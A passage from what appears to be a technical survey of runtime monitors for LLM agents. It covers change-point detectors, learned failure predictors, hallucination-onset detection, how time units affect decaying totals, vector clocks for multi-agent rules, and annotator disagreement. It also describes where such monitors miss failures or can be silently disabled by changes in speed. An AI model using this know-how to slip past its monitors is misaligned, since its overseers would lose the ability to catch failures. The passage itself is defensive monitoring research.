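CUSUM suits small changes that begin suddenly and then last. The formula assumes that the designer knows both distributions and that the steps are independent. Overestimating the change in p₁ hurts detection more than underestimating it. If the failure rate rises to 50% instead of the assumed 30%, the total still grows by 0.42 nats per step with the same weights, compared with 0.51 with the ideal weights. If the rate rises only to 18%, the total no longer tends to rise, and an alarm takes about 420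 steps on average, twice the number left in the run. A designer who is unsure how large the change will be should therefore tune the detector to the smallest change worth catching.

### Shiryaev's probability of a change

CUSUM makes no assumption about when the onset is likely to come. Albert Shiryaev's method, from 1963, starts from such an assumption and calculates the probability that the agent is already failing. The agent is in one of two states, healthy or failing. At each step a healthy agent starts to fail with probability h, and a failing agent stays in that state with probability s. If π_{t−1} is the probability of failing after the previous step, the probability before seeing the new signal is

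π* = s π_{t−1} + h (1 − π_{t−1})

The new signal then changes it according to Bayes' rule:

π_t = π* p₁(Z_t) / (π* p₁(Z_t) + (1 − π*) p₀(Z_t))

If a failing state is permanent, s is 1. Shiryaev showed that in this case, raising an alarm when π_t crosses a threshold gives the shortest average detection delay for a chosen probability of a false alarm.

If h is 1 in 400 and s is 1 in the evenly spaced example, a failed call before the onset raises the probability to only about 4%. After the onset, the probability reaches 40% at step 220, 77% at step 230 and 97% at step 237, where it first exceeds 95%. If the assumptions are correct, at most 5% of alarms at that threshold are false.

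That guarantee depends on h. If only 1 run in 200 fails, h is about 1 in 80,000, and the same series of calls doesn't reach 95% until step 271, which is 34 steps later, because rarer failures require more evidence. If the designer keeps h at 1 in 400 when failures are that rare, the alarms come sooner but far more of them are false.

The probability s makes the method useful for faults that come and go. When s is below 1, the model allows the agent to recover, so a series of healthy signals lowers the estimated probability of a fault faster. A designer who has labelled runs can estimate h and s by counting how often each state follows the other.

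### Detectors for unknown distributions

CUSUM and Shiryaev's method both need p₀ and p₁. An e-detector can work with less. Suppose the designer knows only that a healthy agent's next call fails with a probability of at most 10%, whatever has happened before. Let Z_t be 1 for a failed call and 0 for a successful one, and imagine a gambler whose money changes at every call by the factor

L_t = 1 + β (Z_t − 0.1)

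where β is between 0 and 10. In a healthy run this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Once more than 10% of calls fail, a well-chosen β makes the money grow. With β = 2.22, a failed call multiplies it by 3 and a successful one by 0.78, which are the likelihood ratios of the example.

Money bet at the first step would dwindle during a long healthy period, so the detector places a new bet of 1 at every step and adds up all the bets:

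R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × L_t

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts form. If s is 1, Shiryaev's odds divided by h, π_t / ((1 − π_t)h), also approach this form as h becomes very small. An e-detector can instead use the CUSUM form, C_t = max(1, C_{t−1}) × L_t, which keeps only the best bet.

In general, an e-detector is a non-negative statistic whose average at the time of stopping is never larger than the average stopping time in a healthy run, whatever rule decides when to stop:

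E[R_τ] ≤ E[τ]

The false-alarm guarantee follows. If the monitor stops when R_t reaches a threshold A, then R_τ is at least A, so the average time to a false alarm is also at least A. The steps don't have to be independent, but the 10% limit has to hold after every possible history. An agent that keeps retrying a broken call can violate that limit without having gone wrong.

The table compares the three detectors on the evenly spaced calls. Bold figures mark the alarms.

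| Step | CUSUM (alarm at 8.96) | Shiryaev's probability (alarm at 95%) | Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector (alarm at 7,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2% | 8 |
| 210 | 1.55 | 12% | 51 |
| 220 | 3.10 | 40% | 255 |
| 230 | 4.65 | 77% | 1,203 |
| 237 | 6.95 | **97%** | **11,916** |
| 254 | **9.45** | 99.8% | 142,000 |

The CUSUM and the e-detector both guarantee an ARL of 7,800, but the e-detector raises its alarm 17 steps sooner. Most of the difference arises because the CUSUM's threshold is higher than it needs to be for that guarantee. When both have the same actual ARL, their detection delays are similar.

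Saha and Ramdas address the case in which the designer knows neither the healthy distribution nor the failing one. Their detector adds up the bets against each candidate healthy distribution and takes the smallest sum, so an alarm means that no single candidate fits the whole run well. The detector catches changes in either direction, but the run has to include a healthy period. If an agent has been failing since its first step, its behaviour never changes, so there is no change to detect. Their results on delay apply when the change comes after many more than ln(A) steps, where A is the alarm threshold.

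Another way to handle unknown distributions is to learn from old examples. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train a classifier on healthy data and on data from several known kinds of fault. For each new observation, their test bets on whether the classifier will output the healthy label or the label it has output most often so far. The test works even if the classifier makes many mistakes, as long as it outputs the correct label more often than any other. In the long run, the test also identifies the kind of fault, and Hsu and Shekhar extend it to change detection. The test assumes independent observations, so its guarantees don't carry over directly to an agent's steps.

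### Learned memory and the onset of hallucination

A recurrent neural network can learn both the score and the memory from examples. It carries a list of numbers h_t from step to step and calculates the risk r_t from it:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, Z_t), r_t = σ(w · h_t + c)

Here f is the learned update, w and c are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, learns which parts of h_t to keep and which to replace. Recurrent networks can detect patterns in the order of events that a sum would lose, but they need labelled examples that resemble the runs they will monitor.

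Itkin measured how much this kind of memory helps detect the start of a hallucination, here meaning a false or unsupported passage in generated text. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contained at least one such passage. Itkin took the first marked token as the start. The detectors received 33 features for each token, including the probabilities from the model that wrote the text and scores for whether a statement follows from its source.

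In the training data, a hallucinated token followed 0.44% of normal tokens and 90.7% of hallucinated ones. These rates estimate h and s in Shiryaev's model and imply that a hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. Letting the probabilities depend on the previous two, three or four tokens improved the fit by less than 0.35% for each extra token.

Itkin estimated that the features provide 3.5 nats of evidence per token. With an ARL of 100 tokens, the lower bound described earlier puts the minimum detection delay at ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimation method gave 2.8 nats per token and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens. Both minimums assume independent tokens, and Itkin notes that correlation between tokens makes them too low.

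The detectors were much slower than this:

| Detector, with an ARL of 100 tokens | Average delay among onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| GRU, threshold on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| GRU, with its output added up by a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The two GRU detectors had the delays of 11 to 13 tokens mentioned earlier for caught onsets, about the length of an average hallucinated passage. With misses included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. According to Itkin's abstract, every detector caught under a third of onsets, but the nonlinear score for single tokens caught 40%. That score was slower than the GRU detectors but caught more onsets, so the delays for caught onsets alone make memory look better than the full results do.

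The false-alarm limit was also loose for practical use. The test answers averaged about 126 tokens, so an ARL of 100 tokens means more than one false alarm per clean answer on average. Itkin counted an alarm before the onset as a miss, so frequent false alarms probably caused some of the misses.

To find out where the speed came from, Itkin changed one part of the detector at a time. Going from the linear detector to the GRU with a CUSUM reduced the delay among caught onsets by 19.3 tokens:

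- Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 17.0), or two-thirds of the total.
- Adding up the nonlinear scores with a CUSUM saved 4.5 tokens (1.8 to 7.1), a little under a quarter.
- Replacing the nonlinear score with a GRU saved another 1.9 tokens, which could be chance (−1.0 to 4.7).

When Itkin retrained the detectors five times, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average and the GRU saved 0.9. Accumulation helped reliably, but improving the score for each token helped about three times as much.

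Accumulating a poor score can make detection slower than using no accumulation. A CUSUM that modelled the 33 features as independent normal variables took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear score took without accumulation. For a general score, Itkin shows that the delay is roughly ln(ARL) divided by the information the score uses, which cannot exceed D. The GRU's score used 0.78 nats per token out of the estimated 3.5, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the 11.5 observed. Itkin attributes this difference to the short time scale. The detector catches an onset in fewer tokens than its strongly correlated scores take to become independent, so formulas meant for long delays are inaccurate. The usual correction for correlation would predict about 126 tokens, far more than observed.

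Rescaling the GRU's output could not raise the 0.78 nats, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves their order unchanged. Adding a feature based on five new samples from the model didn't help either, even though it contained new information. One reason is that hallucination changes the spread of the features more than their average, while the scores mainly track the average. A separate CUSUM for changes in spread caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best single-token score.

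### Dubey's test on agents

Dubey studied evidence accumulation using 2,823 agent runs from 25 datasets. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, in three agent frameworks. Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of these runs used real tools, but says in a later section that all of them did, so it is unclear how much of the collection reflects realistic work.

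The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It divides the signals into three groups, or channels: the content of the agent's text, its token uncertainty, and records of its actions. For each channel, an echo-state network predicts the next step. This is a recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the output layer:

h_t = (1 − α) h_{t−1} + α tanh(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

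Here x_t holds the channel's signals at step t, W and V are the fixed random weights, and α controls how quickly old information fades. Training such a monitor took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU. The size of the prediction error, q_t, then enters a CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(q_t) − κ)

The function z rescales the error using healthy runs, and the constant κ makes the total tend to fall while the agent is healthy. The monitor compares the highest of the three totals with the threshold. This CUSUM doesn't need p₁, because any lasting increase in prediction error counts as evidence.

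Dubey compared this monitor with the Mahalanobis distance of each step, which has no memory, on 1,002 runs with an injected failure. The monitor with memory caught 645 of them and the memoryless one 429. The difference depended on how long the run continued after the onset:

| Steps after the onset | Increase in detection rate with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
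| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Some of these runs may come from Dubey's simulator, which wrote the signals directly without running an agent. The two monitors also differ in more than memory, because the Mahalanobis distance combines all signals, whereas the CUSUM monitor keeps a separate total for each channel and uses the highest. In the simulated tests, Dubey found that separating the channels accounted for most of the CUSUM monitor's advantage, so the 40 points are not all due to memory. A GRU with the same arrangement also did better than the echo-state network. But each monitor handled the channels the same way in short and long runs, so the growth from 9 to 40 points suggests that accumulating evidence over more steps helps.

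Two comparisons with other data support this. On two collections of short research tasks, a memoryless monitor had the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.78, and 0.67 against 0.56). In two longer tests, the monitor detected 57% of failures with a Qwen model and 38% with Gemini. The Gemini runs ended sooner after the onset, at a median of 4 steps compared with 8. When Dubey compared runs with similar numbers of steps after the onset, the rates were 56% and 53%.

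On the outside benchmark AFTraj-2K, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the onset, and neither the memoryless monitor nor the one with memory caught any of them. In the few failed runs that continued for at least nine steps after the onset, the memoryless monitor caught 17% and the monitor with memory caught about half. Overall, the monitor with memory caught 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked failing runs above healthy ones fairly well, but its score rarely crossed the threshold in time.

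### Monitors trained on failed runs

Dubey's monitor needs no examples of failure, but supervised monitors use them to learn which early steps tend to precede a failure. Two supervised monitors, PrefixGuard and AgentForesight, differ mainly in what information they store.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a GRU to estimate the chance that a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The training data only need to show whether each run succeeded, because the method labels the earlier steps of a failed run by working backwards from its end. The method converts the text of each step into word statistics, assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and passes the result to the GRU. It makes no language-model calls while the agent works.

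PrefixGuard was tested on four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and command-line work. With thresholds set to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, it caught an average of 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. It also ranked risky steps better than four older log-monitoring methods, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a monitor finds most failures with few false alarms. Averaged over the prediction ranges, its AUPRC was 12 to 22 percentage points above that of the best older method.

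Most of that gain over the older methods seems to come from using the full record of each step instead of a short code for the type of action, rather than from remembering the order of steps. When Huang and colleagues replaced the GRU with an ordinary neural network that carried no memory from step to step, performance fell by 2.4 points on web browsing and 0.5 points on specialised skills, but rose by 2.4 points on customer service and 1.8 points on command-line work.

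Accumulating evidence also seems to require little memory. Huang and colleagues replaced the GRU with a finite-state machine, whose only memory is its current state. The machine had an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark, and kept 91% of the GRU's AUPRC.

These scores may overstate how well PrefixGuard detects trouble in the current run. A monitor trained on outcomes can learn which tasks are hard, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed for other predictors. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents. Their training labels also mark when a failed run is about to end, not when it went wrong.

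Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, use the full text of the run so far as the monitor's memory. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to read it after every step and either let the run continue or raise an alarm, naming the step and the agent responsible. For this purpose they created AFTraj-2K, a dataset of runs by teams of agents working on mathematics, coding and research tasks. They define the onset of failure as the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The researchers inserted this error in some runs and required several language-model judges to agree on it in others.

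The model first learned from pairs of records that differed only in the decisive error, and was trained to raise an alarm when the error was present and otherwise continue. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the step where the error occurred and the agent that made it. On runs held back from training, it raised false alarms in 2.4% of healthy runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed ones. Training helped mainly by preventing false alarms, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified the exact step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of healthy ones.

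The monitor also scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on an outside benchmark, Who&When, finding the right step in 57.69% of runs compared with 38.10%. But these percentages correspond to 15 out of 26 runs and 8 out of 21, or multiples of these, so Zhang and colleagues apparently scored the two models on different sets of runs.

AgentForesight does much better than Dubey's monitor on AFTraj-2K because it doesn't have to wait for a lasting change in behaviour. A wrong town name or a faulty deduction can be visible in the text as soon as the agent writes it. However, AgentForesight needs a call to a 7-billion-parameter model at every step, on a record that keeps growing, while Dubey's monitor took 163 microseconds per step on the same data. AgentForesight also had the advantage of being trained on AFTraj-2K, whereas Dubey's monitor was designed for other agents.

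### When memory pays

Memory helps when the evidence from a single step is too weak to justify an alarm and the run continues long enough to provide more. In the 400-step example, the 200 steps after the onset provide about 31 nats on average, while the alarm needs about 6 to 9. A single failed call provides far too little evidence for an alarm, but the best detectors have time to wait for more.

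In a ten-step run with three steps left after the onset, the same signal provides less than half a nat. The ARL of 195 steps calculated earlier for such runs corresponds to ln(195), or 5.3 nats, so each of the three steps would have to provide about 1.8 nats, more than ten times as much as in the example. Changing from an EWMA to a CUSUM or a GRU can't make up that difference, so the designer needs a more informative signal, such as the output of a model that reads each step's content.

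Itkin's results and the PrefixGuard comparison both suggest improving the score before adding a more complex memory. A CUSUM needs little compute and has few settings, and Itkin found no clear benefit from replacing a CUSUM on a good score with a recurrent network. A learned network is more likely to be worthwhile when the order of events matters and there are enough labelled runs to learn that order. For example, editing a file may be safe only after reading it.

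Long runs can contain both kinds of failure, which is a reason to use a single-step monitor alongside an accumulating one. In Dubey's 1,002 runs, 273 failures were detected only by the accumulating monitor and 57 only by the single-step monitor. Combining their scores raised the average AUROC to 0.826, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the individual monitors, but on seven of eight datasets the combination was no better than the best single monitor.

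Running the CUSUM and a single-step check as separate detectors also adds little delay. If each gets half of the permitted false alarms, the CUSUM in the 400-step example needs twice the ARL, which adds about 4.5 steps to its delay. In return, the single-step check can raise an alarm immediately if the agent does something that healthy agents almost never do.

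## Counting time in steps, tokens or seconds

A CUSUM updates once per observation, so its total is the same whether a step takes the agent a second or an hour. It runs on *sample time*, which is measured in observations, rather than *wall-clock time*, which is measured in seconds. The two are interchangeable for a sensor with a fixed rate. If a thermometer reports once a second, evidence that fades by half in 150 seconds also fades by half in 150 readings.

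An agent has no fixed rate. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 357,161 steps from the everyday work of 43 developers with Claude Code and Codex:

| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its output, per step | 4.9 s | 11.5 s | 20 s | 1.3 min |
| Tools run, per step | 0.1 s | 16.8 s | 10 s | 3.2 min |
| Agent waits for the user's next message | 1.4 min | 47 min | 21 min | 13.9 h |

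Calls longer than a minute make up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Duration also varies within a single tool. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that shell commands in coding tasks spanned three orders of magnitude in duration. The time per turn also depends on the model. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), one turn took 5.8 seconds with one model and 30 seconds with another on the same type of processor.

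The same detection delay in steps can last very different amounts of time. The CUSUM in the 400-step example takes 38 steps on average to detect the onset at an ARL of 7,800. That is about a minute if each step takes 1.5 seconds. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, steps took 28 seconds on average, excluding waits for the user, and at that rate 38 steps would take about 18 minutes.

Tokens are a third unit, and they suit signals that the model produces with every token, such as uncertainty. Itkin's fastest hallucination detector took 11.5 tokens, about a quarter of a second at the median speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude. Tokens are less suitable for memory that must last across steps. The median step produced 214 tokens, but 1% of Claude's steps produced more than 6,500. A detector that discounted old evidence with each token would lose most of it whenever the agent wrote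 one long answer, but none while the agent waited ten minutes for a test suite.

### A total that decays in seconds

Some monitors let old evidence fade by the clock. A *leaky accumulator* keeps a total that loses half its value in a fixed number of seconds:

s_i = 2^(−Δ/T) × s_{i−1} + x_i

Here Δ is the time since the previous step, T is the half-life and x_i is the evidence from the new step. If the interval stays the same, the total settles at a level where the average gain per step equals the loss. Let r be the mean input per step and m the mean level. Then m = 2^(−Δ/T) × m + r, which gives

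m = r / (1 − 2^(−Δ/T))

Suppose the half-life is 150 seconds, each failed call adds 0.15 and the threshold is 0.7. In the 400-step example, 10% of a healthy agent's calls fail, so r is 0.015. With 8 seconds between steps, the average level settles at about 0.41, below the threshold. With 1.53 seconds between steps, it settles at about 2.1 and passes 0.7 after about 56 steps, although nothing is wrong with the agent.

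This happens because the accumulator measures errors per second, not per call. When the interval is short compared with the half-life, the level is roughly 32 times the number of errors per second, so the threshold corresponds to one error every 46 seconds. A healthy agent that takes 1.53 seconds per step makes an error about every 15 seconds. An agent that takes 30 seconds per step and fails on 30% of its calls makes one every 100 seconds. The monitor would usually raise an alarm for the healthy agent and miss the failing one.

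### Modgil's experiment

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, monitored coding agents with HEART, a program that models 18 emotional quantities, including frustration. Eight fixed rules update these quantities based on what the agent does. Frustration ranges from 0 to 1 and has a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor fires at every step where frustration is at least 0.7. In five recorded runs, frustration passed 0.7 between steps 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end, so the monitor fired on 39% to 80% of all steps.

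Modgil first attributed this to agents accumulating frustration faster than it fades. An audit then showed that the replay program had run HEART with zero time between steps, so nothing had faded. According to a later correction, none of the eight rules could lower frustration either. The agents had used language suggesting recovery in 21 of 218 steps, but HEART could not register it.

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied this mistake experimentally, using 20 runs of 25 to 59 steps from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The public records contain no times, so Modgil replayed each run with the same interval before every step, trying nine intervals from 0 to 600 seconds.

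The experiment compared two triggers. A *level trigger* fires at every step while frustration is at or above 0.7. An *edge trigger* fires only when frustration crosses 0.7 from below. It also has *hysteresis*, which means it can't fire again until frustration falls below 0.5, so small movements around 0.7 don't set it off repeatedly.

| Interval | Runs that reached 0.7 | Runs with a near-constant alarm | Level trigger, median firings per run | Edge trigger, range of firings per run |
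|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 s | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 s | 19 | 17 | 16 | 0–2 |
| 15 s | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0–2 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 150 s or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm is near-constant if frustration stays at or above 0.7 for at least 90% of the steps after first reaching that level. This happened in every run at 1 second or less, while at 60 seconds the monitor raised an alarm in only one run.

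To check that HEART was not the cause, Modgil repeated the sweep with two much simpler detectors that used only the record of which steps had errors. One was a leaky accumulator with the settings of the example above, capped at 1. It gave a constant alarm in all 20 runs at an interval of zero and never reached the threshold at intervals of 60 seconds or more. The other was a step-based CUSUM that added 0.9 for an error, subtracted 0.1 for any other step and fired at 1.0. It fired at the same steps at all nine intervals because its formula doesn't include the interval.

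Despite that stability, the CUSUM was not a good detector. Modgil reports 26 firings at every interval. If this is the median per run, as the accompanying plot suggests, the CUSUM fired on roughly half of all steps or more. It fired this often because, with its settings, two errors within nine steps of each other are enough to reach 1.0, and the total tends to keep rising whenever more than 10% of steps have errors. Error rates in these runs ranged from 9% to 64%. Counting in steps removes the dependence on speed, but the designer still has to know how often a healthy agent makes errors.

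The edge trigger fired 0 to 3 times per run in every condition tested, including one live run where it fired once and the level trigger was active on 25 of 32 steps. It spares the operator repeated alarms about the same event, but it first fires at the same crossing as the level trigger. At 0 and 1 second it still fired in all 20 runs, and at 150 seconds or more neither trigger fired.

### Measured intervals and corrections

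Modgil timed five debugging sessions with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on small code repositories to measure how fast a real agent works. The 65 intervals had a median of 1.53 seconds and a maximum of 15.9 seconds. These times are inside the range where HEART gives a constant alarm.

The intervals are probably too short to represent everyday work. For the developers Zhu and colleagues studied, generating the model's output alone took a median of 4.9 seconds per step, more than three times the median for the whole interval in the small sessions.

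A corrected version of Modgil's paper changes three statements:

- The timing data came from a scripted loop, not from Claude Code's own logging as the paper had first said.
- The critical intervals of HEART and the simple accumulator had a correlation of 0.53 across runs. This only reflected the fact that both depend on the error rate, and the correlation fell to −0.007 after allowing for that.
- The abstract had claimed that real coding agents work at a speed that gives constant alarms. The corrected claim covers only the sessions measured. The correction also cites a forthcoming companion study in which a production system with larger models worked more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the modelled frustration never reached its maximum.

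All 20 replayed runs came from one system's submission to the benchmark, and people had labelled only one of them. The experiment therefore measures how often the monitors fired, but gives little evidence of whether those alarms were correct.

### Does any interval work?

Modgil concludes that monitors of this kind do not pick out particular moments at any interval. We can check this for the simple accumulator using the formula for its steady level. The table gives this level, without the cap, for the healthy and failing agents in the 400-step example.

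| Interval | Level with 10% errors | Level with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53 s | 2.13 | 6.39 |
| 5 s | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| 8 s | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 14 s | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 30 s | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 60 s | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The threshold of 0.7 lies between the two levels for intervals from about 4.7 to 14 seconds. At shorter intervals both agents eventually exceed the threshold, and at longer intervals neither does on average.

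Real levels fluctuate around these means, so the fast end of the range is worse than the means alone suggest. At an interval of 8 seconds, the healthy level has a standard deviation of about 0.17 and, by a rough calculation, crosses 0.7 once every 80 steps. At 14 seconds it crosses only about once every 1,000 steps, while the failing agent usually crosses within a few tens of steps of the onset. This is close to the CUSUM's performance at an ARL of 1,000. Fluctuations also push the failing agent's level over the threshold at intervals somewhat longer than 14 seconds, so the useful range extends further at the slow end.

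So a working interval exists, at least when calls are independent and evenly spaced. This is expected because, with a constant interval, the accumulator is a constant multiple of an EWMA with λ = 1 − 2^(−Δ/T). Modgil's sweep may contain such an interval. At 15 seconds, 14 of the 20 runs reached the threshold and the median run had four firings. That would be reasonable if those 14 runs were the ones in trouble, but nobody can tell without labels.

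The lack of alarms at long intervals is partly due to the settings. With 60 seconds between steps, the simple accumulator would settle at 0.62 even if every call failed. It can't reach the 0.7 threshold at any constant interval above about 52 seconds. A longer half-life or a lower threshold would shift the range of intervals at which it can raise an alarm.

Even so, settings in seconds work only near the speed they were chosen for. If the tools took no time, a healthy agent with the 5.8-second model in *The Agent Knew* would settle at 0.57, well above the 0.35 of a failing agent with the paper's 30-second model. No single threshold could classify both agents correctly. Switching models, adding a slow test suite or requiring human approval could therefore disable a monitor without anyone changing its code.

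Variation within a run is harder to judge. When Modgil replayed the runs with the measured sequences of intervals, 19 of 20 still crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. With the same sequences stretched into each run's critical range, 9 of 20 crossed it more than once. But the longest measured gap was 16 seconds, and gaps in everyday use are much longer. The simple accumulator falls from its maximum of 1 to below 0.7 after 77 seconds without an error, so the median wait for a user's reply would be long enough to bring it below that level.

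For a signal that arises once per call, the simplest fix is to set the half-life in steps. The 150-second half-life that worked at a 14-second interval is about 11 steps. An accumulator that halves its total every 11 steps gives the same result at any speed.

### When seconds are the right unit

Some harm depends on elapsed time. An agent that sends unwanted emails or spends money does more damage per minute if it works faster, even if the share of bad actions stays the same. For this kind of harm, a count of bad actions per second is closer to what the operator cares about, and a leaky accumulator is a reasonable way to track it.

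Permissions can also expire. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote three rules with time limits. Exporting data requires consent less than 24 hours old, running a command requires authorisation less than eight hours old, and an agent may operate a device at most twice in six hours. Their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The researchers wrote these test logs themselves, so the result shows only that the rules work as intended. The 1,545 runs they examined from a public banking benchmark had no timestamps, so they could not have been used for this test.

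A stalled agent is the clearest case for measuring time in seconds. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a detector that fires when an agent stays in the same state for five consecutive steps. This can catch an agent that keeps repeating itself, but an agent waiting for a call that never returns produces no steps. Neither this detector nor a CUSUM then receives any new data, so the monitor needs a timeout in seconds.

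A timeout that is too short also causes false alarms. If 4% of calls take more than a minute, as in the data of Zhu and colleagues, a one-minute limit would flag about 16 calls in a run of 400. On a web-browsing benchmark, *SPORK* (2026) measured a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds, but 5% of waits were 70 seconds or longer. Separate limits for each tool help only partly, because the same shell tool may list a folder or run a full test suite. Some legitimate work is very slow, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that automated research tasks can take several hours.

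### Order across several agents

When several agents work together, their events have no single order that all of them can see. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of an agent that decides whether to merge a code change after another agent has tested it. The tests pass, and the merging agent receives this result. A later test fails, but the merging agent has to decide before the message about it arrives.

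A *vector clock* records what each agent could have known. Each agent keeps a list with one count for every agent in the group. It adds 1 to its own count at each of its events and attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger count for each agent, then adds 1 to its own count for the receipt.

Suppose the testing agent's first four events are a test pass, sending that result, a test failure, and sending that result. After the merging agent receives the first message, its count for the testing agent is 2, which covers the pass but not the failure. The agent merges under Bollig's rule, which allows a merge if the latest visible test result is a pass for the same version of the code and a security check has also cleared that version.

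Bollig proves that each agent's local evaluation of such a rule always agrees with the rule's formal definition. With four agents, the check took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with 32 agents and a different rule, it added 17 kilobytes to each message.

The merge was correct given the information the agent had, but the code was still broken. A central monitor that sorted all events by send time would have detected the failure and blocked the merge. Vector clocks are therefore suitable for judging whether an agent followed its rules, while a monitor for system-wide failures should use every available log. Sorting those logs by time requires the agents' clocks to agree. Arrival order is easier to obtain, but it can differ from the order in which the events happened.

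A vector clock also contains no durations, so it can show that a test came before a merge, but not how long before. Designers add *freshness limits*, in steps or in seconds, to restrict how old an event can be. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) built a monitor for an agent that repairs computer systems. The monitor allows a repair only if someone approved it at most six monitor steps ago and the agent saved a checkpoint at most three steps ago. In 35 tests that varied the ages of the approval and the checkpoint, the monitor applied both limits exactly.

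A limit set in steps depends on which events the monitor counts. Ferrando's monitor counts every attempt it holds for a decision and every successful tool call. If someone filtered out routine diagnostic calls to save computing time, an approval from eight steps ago might count as only five steps old, and the monitor would accept it. With or without the filter, the monitor would need timestamps to distinguish an approval given this morning from one given last week.

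### Disagreement about when to intervene

A detection delay also depends on where the count starts. Modgil gave three trained annotators the same written instructions and asked them to mark where someone should have intervened in a 56-step run. The agent in that run struggled for a long time before fixing a bug.

The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 steps. No step had marks from all three, and only six had marks from two. Krippendorff's alpha for all three was 0.047, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The two annotators who agreed most shared three steps, compared with about one expected by chance, while the pair who agreed least shared none, compared with an expected one to two.

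The annotators also disagreed about whether to pause the agent, make it reconsider its approach or ask it to clarify what it was doing. One annotator chose clarification for 13 of 15 marked steps, and another chose to pause the agent at most once. One of the three had to redo the task after marking 53 of the 56 steps, which suggests that the instructions were hard to apply.

Agreement may be better when the question is narrower. In Pan and colleagues' study, a language model and human annotators usually placed the first uncorrected error within a step of each other. An uncorrected error leaves evidence in the record, whereas the right moment to intervene also depends on how disruptive an interruption would be and how likely the agent is to recover without help. Modgil's result comes from a single run, so the level of agreement could be quite different elsewhere. But a monitor tuned to one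 annotator's marks on this run would have learned to interrupt at steps that the other two mostly considered fine.

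## Choosing a window

Many monitors average a signal over a window of recent observations, whereas a CUSUM keeps a running total. The window's length determines which faults the monitor can detect and how quickly.

The *length* W is the number of observations in the window. The *stride* is the number of steps between calculations. The *overlap* is the number of observations that successive windows share, which is W minus the stride. The *weighting* determines how much each observation counts. In the 400-step example, a window of 20 calls with a stride of 20 gives 20 separate blocks. A stride of 1 gives 381 windows, each sharing 19 calls with the one before.

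There are four common types:

- *Fixed windows* are blocks that follow one another without overlap. They are simple, but a fault that starts in the middle of a block has only half a block in which to show up before the count starts again.
- *Sliding windows* move forward by less than their own length, usually by one step.
- *Exponentially weighted windows* are the EWMAs described earlier. For independent observations, an EWMA with λ = 2/(W + 1) is as noisy as a plain average of W observations, so λ = 0.095 corresponds to a window of 20.
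- *Adaptive windows* grow while the signal is stable and shrink when it changes.

Sliding windows also catch temporary faults. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score generated video worlds, because comparing only the start with the end misses a collapse in the middle.

### Short and long windows

The average over a short window is noisy, but a long window dilutes brief faults. Suppose the failure rate in the example rises from 10% to 30% for ten calls and then returns to normal. The table compares this brief fault with a lasting one, both relative to the normal fluctuation of the average.

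| Window length | Standard deviation when healthy | Ten-call fault, in standard deviations | Lasting fault, once it fills the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 9.5 points | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 calls | 6.7 points | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 calls | 4.2 points | 0.9 | 4.7 |
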